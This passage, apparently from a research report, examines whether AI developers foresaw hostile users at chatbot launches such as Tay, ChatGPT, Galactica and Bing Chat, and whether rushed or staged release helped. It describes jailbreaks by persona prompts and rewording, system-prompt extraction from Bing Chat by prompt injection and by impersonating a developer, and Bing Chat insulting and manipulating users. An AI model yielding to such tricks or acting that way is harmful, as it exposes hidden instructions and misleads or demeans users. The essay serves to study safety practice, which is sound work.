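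Some of this optimism may not be real. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), a critique that borrows Weinstein's title, showed that unbiased answers can look optimistic for purely statistical reasons. Suppose 90 students in a class of 100 have a 1% chance of some illness, and the other ten have a 50% chance. The average is 5.9%, so if everyone knows their own risk, 90 students will correctly say theirs is below average. Similarly, if a few chatbot launches go very badly and the rest have little trouble, most developers could be right to expect a better launch than average.

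In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) trace over-optimistic forecasts to a different habit, the tendency to treat each problem as unique. People tend to base a forecast on their own plan (the inside view) and neglect the statistics of similar cases (the outside view). Kahneman had once done this himself, on a team writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to need another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this when he made his own estimate but had not used it.

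The builders of the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France predicted that trains would run by June 1993, at a cost of £4.9 billion. By the time Buehler (1994) wrote about the project, the opening had slipped to May 1994 and the expected cost had more than doubled. This is an example of the planning fallacy, in which people are confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late.

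A developer taking the inside view of a chatbot launch looks at its own preparation. It has trained the model to refuse, had a red team attack it for weeks, and fixed what the red team found. Taking the outside view means looking at other launches. Of the ten launches in the earlier table with a known exploit, eight had one within three days. The table is tilted towards launches that went wrong, but a team that expects a quiet first week still needs a reason to think its own launch will be different.

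These studies concern life events and building schedules, which involve no opponent. A closer parallel is competitor neglect, the habit of making plans without asking how rivals will respond, because hostile users also respond by changing their attack when a safeguard stops them. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, praises a later article by Lovallo and Kahneman for describing this habit among business executives.

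### What AI developers expect of their own work

There is little direct evidence about AI developers. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, asked researchers to discuss "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" in the papers they submitted. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read these statements in 35 of the accepted papers. Some researchers were sure their work could do no harm. One team wrote that a failure of its method would confuse engineers but have no bad ethical or social consequences. Others put the responsibility on whoever used the work later, or argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. Some admitted they could not tell what their work would lead to.

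Boyarskaya and her colleagues conjecture that developers often miss harms through "failures of imagination". They add that checklists may limit imagination further by shaping which harms people consider. Microsoft's preparations for Tay fit this conjecture. The company had written a rule about Gamergate, which it already knew about, but overlooked the "repeat after me" command.

The study quotes examples without counting them, so it does not show how common overconfidence was. The researchers may also have feigned some of their confidence, because they wrote their statements for conference reviewers, who might have thought less of a paper that dwelt on its own dangers.

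*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) analyses recorded AI incidents and attributes 30.9% of them to irresponsible or unintended use of the software or to overreliance on it. This suggests that such failures are common, but not that developers failed to expect them. To test developers for optimism bias, researchers could ask them before launch how soon users will break their own product and how soon users will break a rival's. Developers would show the bias if they consistently expected their own product to last longer and the outcomes proved them wrong. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

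### ChatGPT before its launch

ChatGPT is the best test case available because several of its builders have described what they expected. OpenAI made it from GPT-3.5, a model it was already selling to software developers. Few people at the company were impressed by the chatbot. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved it in the autumn of 2022, then reversed that decision in November after the alternatives failed to catch on internally.

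OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview", meaning an unfinished system released to collect feedback. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that about 50 friends and family members had tried a prototype, and that Nick Turley, now the head of product, emailed each of them every day. Testers in such close contact with the product team were unlikely to try to attack the product.

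In mid-November, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the final decision to launch on November 30. Most of the system was ready, but the team had not tested it for security weaknesses. They cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and concentrated on red-teaming.

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people involved. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making AI do what its users want, said that everybody at OpenAI had tried to break the model, and that outside groups had done the same. Trusted users also got early access. These tests produced unwanted answers, but Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that GPT-3.5 produced all of them too, and that OpenAI knew GPT-3.5 was "already safe enough". The team therefore held ChatGPT to the same standard as earlier models. John Schulman, another interviewee, said the team's biggest concern was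 that ChatGPT made things up.

This reasoning has the same flaw as relying on XiaoIce's record for Tay. GPT-3.5 had been available mainly to people building software, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT for free.

OpenAI had also just seen Meta's launch of Galactica fail. Meta had withdrawn the model 13 days earlier, after users had it write serious-sounding articles on topics such as land squid and the health benefits of eating ground glass (*More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*). According to The Verge, this failure added to the team's worries, and some people wanted to wait and release something more polished.

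### The first days

OpenAI (2022) warned in its 30 November announcement that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that its content filter would miss some unsafe material. Users could report bad answers and enter a contest to win up to $500 in credits. OpenAI said it was particularly interested in harmful answers that might arise in "non-adversarial conditions", when nobody was trying to provoke them. It also wanted to hear about new risks.

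Users started attacking ChatGPT almost immediately. The AI Incident Database's *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease* dates the incident to launch day and lists 11 reports of it. Some users gave the chatbot a persona with looser rules, and others used prompt injection. Many used simpler methods, and an Insider article in the database describes people getting past the safeguards just by rewording a question. The Times reported claims that ChatGPT had given tips on building bombs and stealing cars.

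Steven Piantadosi, who runs a language laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, got ChatGPT to write a program that classed only white or Asian men as good scientists. Alba (2022), in *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, reports that OpenAI soon changed the chatbot's response to this request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that people give such answers a "thumbs down" to help the company improve the system.

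### What surprised OpenAI

The number of users surprised OpenAI far more than the jailbreaks did. The Verge reports that in an internal poll, most employees guessed ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and that when someone suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic. ChatGPT passed a million within five days. The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2023), described a betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users, and reported that some safety staff had not realised the launch had happened.

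All four of Heaven's interviewees said that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised them, and Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would probe its politics. But Leike said they had known before the release that jailbreaking was possible. Agarwal said that users had to try "convoluted methods", and that the company had not completely missed this, but elsewhere in the interview she said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got round ChatGPT's refusals. If it was easy, the people at the company who were trying to break the model would almost certainly have noticed.

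A developer that underestimates how many people will use a system also underestimates how many will attack it. Suppose, as before, that one user in 1,000 attacks a system, that each attacker makes ten attempts, and that a rare exploit works once in 100,000 attempts. With 50,000 users, there would be 500 attempts and a 0.5% chance that anyone finds the exploit. With a million users the chance is about 10%, and with the 30 million that ChatGPT had after two months, it is about 95%. A team that expected 50,000 users could reasonably have ignored such an exploit. But the jailbreaks from the first day were much easier to find, and even 10,000 users would probably have found them.

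The poll is also hard to explain by optimism bias. OpenAI's employees underestimated their product's success and, as a result, its attackers. People who are too pessimistic about a launch can prepare too little for hostile users because they expect little interest in it.

### Launching with open eyes

A developer could forecast every attack correctly and still launch. Suppose another month of testing would prevent $6 million of harm but cost the developer $2 million in lost business. If the developer paid for all the harm, it would keep testing. If it pays for only a tenth, the extra month saves it only $600,000, so it does better by launching now. Users and strangers bear the rest of the harm, as did the people in the photographs that Grok altered. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because somebody else bears much of the harm.

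Competition gives developers more to lose from each month of delay. According to an anniversary article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some OpenAI employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product, but Altman went ahead, hoping to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people would use it. Asking what "the company" foresaw can therefore be misleading, because some employees may have foreseen the trouble while others made the decision. The safety staff who missed the launch were presumably not consulted.

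Researchers who study large projects disagree about whether overly optimistic forecasts are honest mistakes or deliberate. Flyvbjerg argues that Lovallo and Kahneman underrate the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. A team that needs its managers' approval for a launch has a similar reason to knowingly overstate the strength of its safeguards. To an outsider, the resulting forecast would look just like one produced by optimism bias.

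### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI defends releasing imperfect systems with an argument it calls iterative deployment. Testers cannot predict everything people will do with a new system. If the developer releases a fairly weak model first, users will reveal its flaws while the harm they can do is still small, and the developer can use what it learns to protect the next, stronger model. If it waited until a model seemed perfect, it would learn the same lessons later, from a system that could do more damage.

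OpenAI has some evidence for this. Its announcement of ChatGPT credited some of the safeguards to lessons from the earlier systems GPT-3 and Codex, and Agarwal said the company added the jailbreaks users found to its training and testing data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scams and covert influence campaigns, and says two years of such reports have taught the company how attackers try to abuse its models. A red team could have thought of romance scams, but would have struggled to predict how criminals would fit a chatbot into their existing work.

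Some claims about what testing cannot find go too far. The journalist Kevin Roose brought out unsettling behaviour in Bing Chat by talking to it at length. When they discussed it in February 2023, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). But a tester could have discovered them in the same way.

Piantadosi told Alba he was disappointed that OpenAI had made users responsible for fixing the problem, when the company needed to look seriously at the model's design, training data and goals. Release may well be a good way to find flaws, but that does not justify leaving known flaws for users to report.

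Developers may also learn these lessons too late to act on them easily. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote the technology scholar David Collingridge's dilemma that nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive. This gives a developer a reason to release early, before much depends on the system. But ChatGPT had more than 30 million users within two months, so OpenAI had very little time in which it could have withdrawn it easily.

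What a developer learns from a release also depends on what it measures. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that a change OpenAI made in 2025 increased the use of ChatGPT but put some users at risk. DT Next's *Moral hazard* calls on the company to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do with other safety data. Neither article is about hostile users, but similar reports on jailbreaks would let outsiders check whether a developer had applied the lessons of one release to the next. In 2023, Leike defended the policy of releasing, watching and reacting. He left for Anthropic the following year, saying that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

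The argument for releasing an imperfect system is weakest for very capable models, because the first misuse of one might already do serious harm. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and therefore required stronger safeguards. In an interview that week, Altman said he suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). In 2023, Schulman had told Heaven, "You can't wait until your system is perfect to release it." The two remarks are compatible, but Altman's puts much more emphasis on work before launch.

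### How to tell ignorance from acceptance

The best evidence would be a forecast that the developer wrote before launch and that was precise enough to turn out wrong. OpenAI correctly warned that ChatGPT would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, but the warning would have been correct whether ChatGPT gave one harmful answer or a million. A more useful forecast would give the probability of a specific event, such as someone publishing a universal jailbreak within a week of launch.

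It takes a series of launches to test a forecast of 20%, because the outcome of a single launch can hardly refute it. If a developer forecast a 20% chance of the jailbreak at each of ten launches and it happened at six, the forecasts were almost certainly too low. Had they been right, and the launches independent, there would have been less than a 1% chance of six or more jailbreaks. The developer would need to file its forecasts with an auditor or regulator, since it might make a public forecast gloomy only to protect itself from embarrassment.

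A developer that expects attacks should have prepared for them, for example by keeping staff on duty and building a way to block new methods quickly. OpenAI had a filter, a feedback form and a plan to update the model regularly. But Turley remembers thinking that the team would release ChatGPT and come back after the holiday to see what people wanted, which does not sound like preparation for a difficult first week. Scatter Lab promised the first results of a better defence for Lee Luda within three months, so it presumably had not prepared one before launch.

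A quick repair is weaker evidence that a developer foresaw hostile use. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's answer about good scientists within days, but it could have done so without having expected the question.

How readily a developer withdraws a system is also evidence of what it was willing to accept. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and Meta withdrew Galactica after two days, which suggests that the results were worse than either company had been willing to accept. Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online, and had required users to acknowledge beforehand that it might offend them. But a developer might also foresee trouble and plan to withdraw the system if trouble occurred. An outsider could recognise such a plan only if the developer had stated the condition in advance, for example by promising to switch the system off if a jailbreak gave real help with a weapon. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned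 a planned release, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Dropping a planned release is easier than withdrawing a product that millions of people already use, so this is only partial evidence of what the company would do after a launch.

### Hindsight

After an event, people tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Anyone who has heard about Tay's "repeat after me" function can see the danger in it, and may conclude that Microsoft was careless. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's title, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, may sound like hindsight bias, although their argument did not require Microsoft to have predicted the particular attack. Boyarskaya and colleagues also caution that new harms are difficult to foresee, even when they seem predictable afterwards.

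Developers may also overstate in hindsight what they foresaw. When OpenAI's staff said in March 2023 that they had known about jailbreaking all along, thousands of people had already jailbroken ChatGPT, and saying otherwise would have been embarrassing. The announcement of 30 November 2022 is better evidence, because OpenAI wrote it before knowing the outcome. It confirms that the company expected some harmful answers, but it does not mention jailbreaks or suggest that OpenAI expected many people to look for them.

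A long list of possible dangers does not prove that a developer expected the one that occurred, because a list of 200 ways a chatbot could go wrong will probably include whichever one happens. To find out what the developer expected, an outsider would need to know how likely it thought each danger was and which ones it spent money on.

### Which explanation fits which launch?

| Launch | Signs that the developer did not foresee the trouble | Signs that it foresaw or accepted the trouble |
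|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft admitted "a critical oversight" and withdrew it | Filters, and a rule about Gamergate |
| Lee Luda, 2020 | No better defence ready; suspended after 19 days | A filter for insults that testers had met |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | None known | Warned users in advance; kept it online |
| Galactica, 2022 | Withdrawn after two days | None known |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Expected far fewer users and less interest in its politics | Warned of harmful answers; kept it online |
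| GPT-5, 2025 | None known | Published jailbreak results no better than comparable with older models' |
| Grok's altered images, 2025–26 | Restricted the feature after about two weeks | Musk promoted Grok as edgier than its rivals |

A failure to foresee hostile use best explains what happened with Tay, and probably with Lee Luda and Galactica too. Acceptance explains more of what happened after ChatGPT. By 2023 every large developer knew that users would try to jailbreak a new chatbot and that some would succeed, and Anthropic said so before it released Claude Fable 5. These companies could still be wrong about which method would work, how soon someone would find it and how many people would use it.

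The case that developers accept hostile use rests partly on companies not saying they were surprised, but a surprised company has little reason to say so. The case that optimism bias keeps developers from foreseeing hostile use is even weaker. Microsoft overlooked one function in Tay, but an unbiased team could have done the same. If developers were biased, their forecasts would err in the same direction across launches, and they have published too few forecasts for anyone to check.

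## Do launch deadlines and public demonstrations cut testing short?

A developer can expect hostile users and still run out of time to prepare for them. Since late 2022, employees at several AI companies have complained of rushed launches, and the companies have usually replied that their tests were sufficient. Meta's Galactica and Microsoft's Bing Chat came out within three months of each other. They are the best cases to start with because people who worked on them have since explained some of their decisions.

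### Galactica's three days

On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other documents. Meta said the model could summarise papers, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles, among other things, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. The website promised "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said users could type in some text and get back a paper with references and formulas.

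The team had tested the model for bias, offensive language and truthfulness. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) reported that it did better than older models on most of these tests. In one test, the model continued 5,000 opening phrases by only about 15 words each, and the team measured how offensive the continuations were. Another test had 817 questions on subjects such as health and law. The largest version of Galactica got 26% right, against 21% for an earlier Meta model. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that this was still low, and wrote that a way of verifying a model's output was "critical for production applications". None of these tests had the model write a whole article, which the website offered on any subject the user chose.

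Users soon asked for articles that Meta would not have wanted. The journalist Tristan Greene got articles on the benefits of suicide and of being white, and incorrect instructions for making napalm (Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*). Scientists asked about subjects they knew. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, found that Galactica cited papers that did not exist, some under the names of real researchers. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, judged 85% of Galactica's article about him to be false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

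The demonstration had a filter, but it worked badly. Vice reported that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, so a scientist could get no help with research on AIDS. The filter also failed to stop Greene from getting his article on suicide.

Meta took the demonstration offline early on Thursday, its third day, but left the model available to researchers.

### Misuse or a faulty product?

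LeCun blamed the users after the withdrawal, tweeting, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it." He also argued that Galactica was a demonstration, not a finished product, and that it would help scientists write the way a driving assistant helps drivers. Black replied to this kind of argument that false but convincing text would slip into real scientific papers despite any warning about errors. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole idea because, she said, a language model has information only about how words are distributed in its training text, and none about what is true.

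LeCun's defence works for Greene's articles, because someone who requests an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass knows that it will be nonsense and could have written it himself. It doesn't work for the invented references, because Black was using Galactica as Meta had invited people to. Scientists acting in good faith would have had to check every reference, which would have taken up much of the time the model was supposed to save. The website had also promised much more than an experiment, which weakens the case for holding Galactica to a lower standard as a demonstration.

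In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, praised Meta's research but wished the company had assessed the risks more thoroughly before opening the demonstration to the public, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also thought distrust of Meta had made the reaction harsher. By comparison, Stability AI had met little criticism after releasing an image generator with few safeguards.

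### A small team that wanted to be first

Ross Taylor, who led the work on Galactica, later admitted that the launch had been careless. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, he said his team of eight was overstretched, had "lost situational awareness", and had released a base model "without checks". A base model has not had the further training that teaches a model to answer helpfully and decline some requests. The team had anticipated criticism and had put four warnings about invented facts on the site.

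In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor told Lambert in 2024 that his team had wanted to be first, although OpenAI had perhaps 200 people working on language models. They thought a demonstration might be premature but would quickly show them what people wanted to ask. Taylor now thinks they took too much risk.

The pressure to launch seems to have come from the team's own wish to get ahead of a rival, and Taylor did not mention a deadline from Meta's management. The public demonstration replaced some of the user research the team could have done privately.

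He also said that Galactica's citations had worked well, but that for the website the team raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate, so the good citation results in the paper were a poor guide to what Black would get from the website.

### The complaint from India

Microsoft had much longer to test Bing Chat. It began testing a chatbot codenamed Sydney, which used earlier models, in India in late 2020, according to a company statement quoted in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023).

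On 23 November 2022, a user called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the Bing chatbot was misbehaving. In the exchange Gupta posted, the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Gupta had also become aggressive and sworn at the chatbot, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled replies other people got after the launch.

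Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The company's representative on the forum did not seem to know what the users were talking about. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later admitted that his team had missed some cases.

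The trial had therefore produced a warning 76 days before the launch, but it never reached the people who could have acted on it. A longer trial would not have helped unless somebody read the complaints. A few forum posts are easy to overlook, and an aggressive user might not have seemed typical.

OpenAI, which supplied the new model, also warned Microsoft. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI advised against rushing the model into Bing without further training, but Microsoft went ahead.

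### Bing Chat after 7 February

Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product. At first only selected testers could use it. On 8 February one of them, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu, used prompt injection to extract its system prompt. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), the prompt included the codename Sydney and an instruction not to reveal that name. On 9 February another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same text by posing as a developer at OpenAI. By 10 February Liu's method had stopped working, so he found another.

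Testers could have tried this kind of attack before the launch. Willison (2024) writes in *Notes from Bing Chat* that he published his article naming prompt injection in September 2022, five months earlier.

Other users ran into trouble without attacking the system. One asked when the new Avatar film was showing in Blackpool. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing said the film would come out in December 2022 and called that the future, even though it gave the current date as 12 February 2023. It then insisted that the year was 2022. A widely shared post showed it telling the user, "You have not been a good user".

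Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien was trying out the chatbot when it began to complain about past news coverage of its mistakes. It insulted his appearance and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In its long conversation with Kevin Roose, the chatbot declared its love for him and said he did not love his wife. He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) reports that the chatbot gave him sensible advice and then went back to declaring its love.

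### Long conversations and short ones

Microsoft blamed the trouble mostly on long conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, it said that after 15 or more questions the model could lose track of which one it was answering. The model also tended to copy the user's tone, but Microsoft thought this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would not encounter it.

That may explain much of what happened to Roose, though not why the chatbot returned to romance after he asked about rakes. It doesn't explain the answer about Avatar, because the first reply was already wrong. An ordinary tester checking film times could have found that error in a minute.

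On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. It wrote that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But one of its executives, Yusuf Mehdi, told NPR that the preview had reached a million testers. If each tester had one conversation, 1% would be 10,000 conversations that long. Mehdi said only a handful had gone wrong.

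Many users asked for longer conversations, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. In the post announcing the change, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft wrote that such long sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". But Gupta's complaint, though about an earlier model, weakens the claim by Microsoft's technology chief that the hostile replies were impossible to discover before launch.

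Only Liu and von Hagen clearly used exploits, and they did little harm. The user who asked about Avatar was an ordinary customer. Roose and O'Brien are harder to classify, since reporters trying out a new product naturally look for its limits. Bing Chat's first two weeks are therefore stronger evidence that Microsoft tested too little for ordinary use than that it underestimated hostile users. The limit on turns dealt with long conversations, but it would not have stopped Liu's attack or the mistake about the film.

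### What employees reported

Press accounts from 2023 describe pressure to hurry at several companies. In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) published an article based on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, who said that ChatGPT's success had led to pressure to move faster. Meta employees had circulated memos asking for quicker approval of AI products, and Google had reportedly proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harm.

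That March, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch of the company's chatbot because they thought it made false and dangerous statements. Ten months earlier, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had raised concerns about disinformation and the decline of critical thinking, which more testing for rude replies would not have addressed. Both companies released their chatbots anyway, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

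Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study and reduce the potential harms of Bing Chat's technology before release. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that a company trying to anticipate every interaction may lose to a faster competitor, but he still thought Microsoft had released the chatbot irresponsibly.

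The most detailed account of a shortened test, published by The Washington Post in July 2024, concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched that May. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressed to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party celebrating the model. The team did the tests in a single week.

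A member of the testing team, speaking for OpenAI, said a week had been enough, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that the team had already checked. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

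These accounts are compatible. The staff who complained had expected the model to pass, and a test can give the right result even if the people running it have no time to investigate a surprise. The fallback plan was sensible because it let OpenAI reject the new version without missing its deadline. But OpenAI also warned its safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results, so the advisers might have missed a reason to use the plan.

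In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its tests further. Staff and outside groups sometimes had less than a week for testing, compared with six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). One tester called this "reckless". Several outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the same report, which drew on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). When a journalist asked about it, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated rules for assessing dangerous models.

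The amount of testing may not have shrunk as much as its duration, which fell from months to days. Companies had automated many tests by 2025, so a day of testing could cover more than it had in 2023. Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort, since 125 people could do GPT-5's 5,000 hours of red-teaming in one working week.

Companies sometimes postpone a launch. In a more recent case, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 while it strengthened its security systems and practices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It announced the model 27 days after the post about the delay. In the weeks before the delay, AI companies had disclosed several security incidents, and a US senator had written to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding information. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have waited without that attention, or whether it spent any of the extra time testing for jailbreaks.

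### How a fixed date squeezes testing

Testing usually comes last, so delays in earlier work reduce the time left for it. Suppose a company plans 10 weeks to finish a model and four weeks to test it before a fixed launch date. If finishing the model takes 13 weeks, 30% longer than planned, only one week remains for testing, 75% less than planned.

Testers can ask for a delay but often can't insist on one. Google's reviewers objected and were overruled. OpenAI's safety advisers received a summary of the risks in GPT-4o and could recommend changes, but the decision belonged to the company's leaders. When testers can only advise, a scheduled launch makes it harder for anyone to act on the problems they find.

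A veto would strengthen testers' position, but it could also distort their judgement. If they would be blamed for an exploit but not for lost business, they might delay a model over a trivial flaw. A company could avoid this by writing down in advance which results would stop a launch. Managers would then have to break that rule to go ahead, rather than just overrule a tester.

The hurry also encourages developers to change the model in the final days, but test results apply only to the version that the team tested. Borgmann mentions in *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a short personal-website summary of the Financial Times report, that OpenAI often tested earlier versions instead of the final one. If the red team finds an exploit on Thursday and the engineers retrain the model on Friday to fix it, the company launches a model on Monday that nobody has attacked. Freezing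 the model before the last round of tests prevents this, but it also postpones any repair that the tests suggest.

### Would more time have helped?

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of what a longer test can achieve. The table shows the chance that a team making 2,500 attempts a week misses an exploit.

| How often the exploit works | One week | Four weeks | Sixteen weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
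| Once in 1,000 attempts | 8% | Under 0.01% | Practically none |
| Once in 10,000 | 78% | 37% | 2% |
| Once in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 67% |

Cutting testing from four weeks to one makes the team more likely to miss the first two kinds of exploit, but they would probably miss the third either way. More time lets the team remove the easier exploits, though the rare ones remain. That is an improvement even if somebody still breaks the system on its first day.

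Galactica invented references often enough that a few scientists could have found the problem in an afternoon. But Ng wrote at the time that nobody yet knew how to make such models reliably factual, and Taylor doubts that a better model would have saved the launch. Extra weeks would have helped only if Meta had used them to change the product. For example, the team had agreed to supply a writing assistant to Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers, and could have tried that with a small group first.

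Microsoft could have introduced Bing Chat's limit on turns before the launch, since it needed only ten days to do so afterwards. The system prompt was harder to protect. Liu obtained it again after Microsoft blocked his first method, which suggests that delaying the launch by a few weeks would have stopped particular attacks without removing the weakness.

GPT-4o's hurried tests mostly covered catastrophic risks, while Pliny's jailbreak was a general way around the model's refusals. Another month spent testing its biology capabilities might have been worthwhile, but it probably would not have prevented that jailbreak. Long red-teaming did not prevent a quick jailbreak of GPT-5 either.

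A developer could learn whether a deadline cut testing short by recording when its testers found each serious exploit. If they found 40 in the first week, then 20, 10 and 5 in the next three, another week would probably yield two or three more. If they were still finding a dozen a week at launch, the company stopped testing too soon. Comparing launches that had long and short tests would be less informative, because companies may test their most capable models longest. Those models also attract the most attackers, so long tests could appear to do no good.

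## Does releasing a system in stages narrow the gap?

A company with no time for more testing can still release its system in stages, starting with a small group of users and widening access step by step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) explains that the time between stages is meant for reducing risk, for example by watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. Serious research of this kind generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

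Releasing a system in stages can add early users' attempts to those of the test team, give the developer time to fix the flaws those users find, and limit the harm from an exploit because few people can use it. It is hard to get all three benefits at once, because the people most likely to find an exploit are also most likely to misuse it.

### How many attackers get in early?

Suppose a chatbot will eventually have ten million users, of whom one in 1,000 is hostile. Each hostile user makes 100 attempts over a month, and a rare exploit works once in 100,000 attempts. The developer can release the chatbot first to a random sample of these users, or to a vetted group in which only one in 100,000 is hostile.

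| Who has access | Hostile users | Attempts | Chance that someone finds the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 vetted users | 1 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 users chosen at random | 100 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 million users chosen at random | 1,000 | 100,000 | 63% |
| All 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

The vetted group would almost certainly miss the exploit. Even if someone found it, the group would do very little harm, since only one member wants to misuse it. A random sample of the same size is 100 times as likely to find the exploit, but up to 100 people could then copy it. A developer who wants an early stage to work as a test has to let in some hostile users and accept some misuse.

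Early users may also want to stay on good terms with the developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors might seem to risk losing their early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, which would also bring in a wider range of uses. The board could reserve places for people who enjoy trying to break systems.

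Loose selection of early users can admit hostile ones by accident. Kevin Liu got into Bing Chat through its waiting list and extracted the chatbot's system prompt a day after the announcement, so Microsoft learned of that exploit while access was still limited.

Another way to admit hostile users safely is to give everyone a weaker version of the model first. OpenAI did this in 2019.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

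GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or mass-produce abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited what the model could do but not who could use it.

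Between releases, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse on public forums and only a few explicit plans. These discussions had died down by mid-May, and OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted most of them. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The company concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought, but warned that it could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

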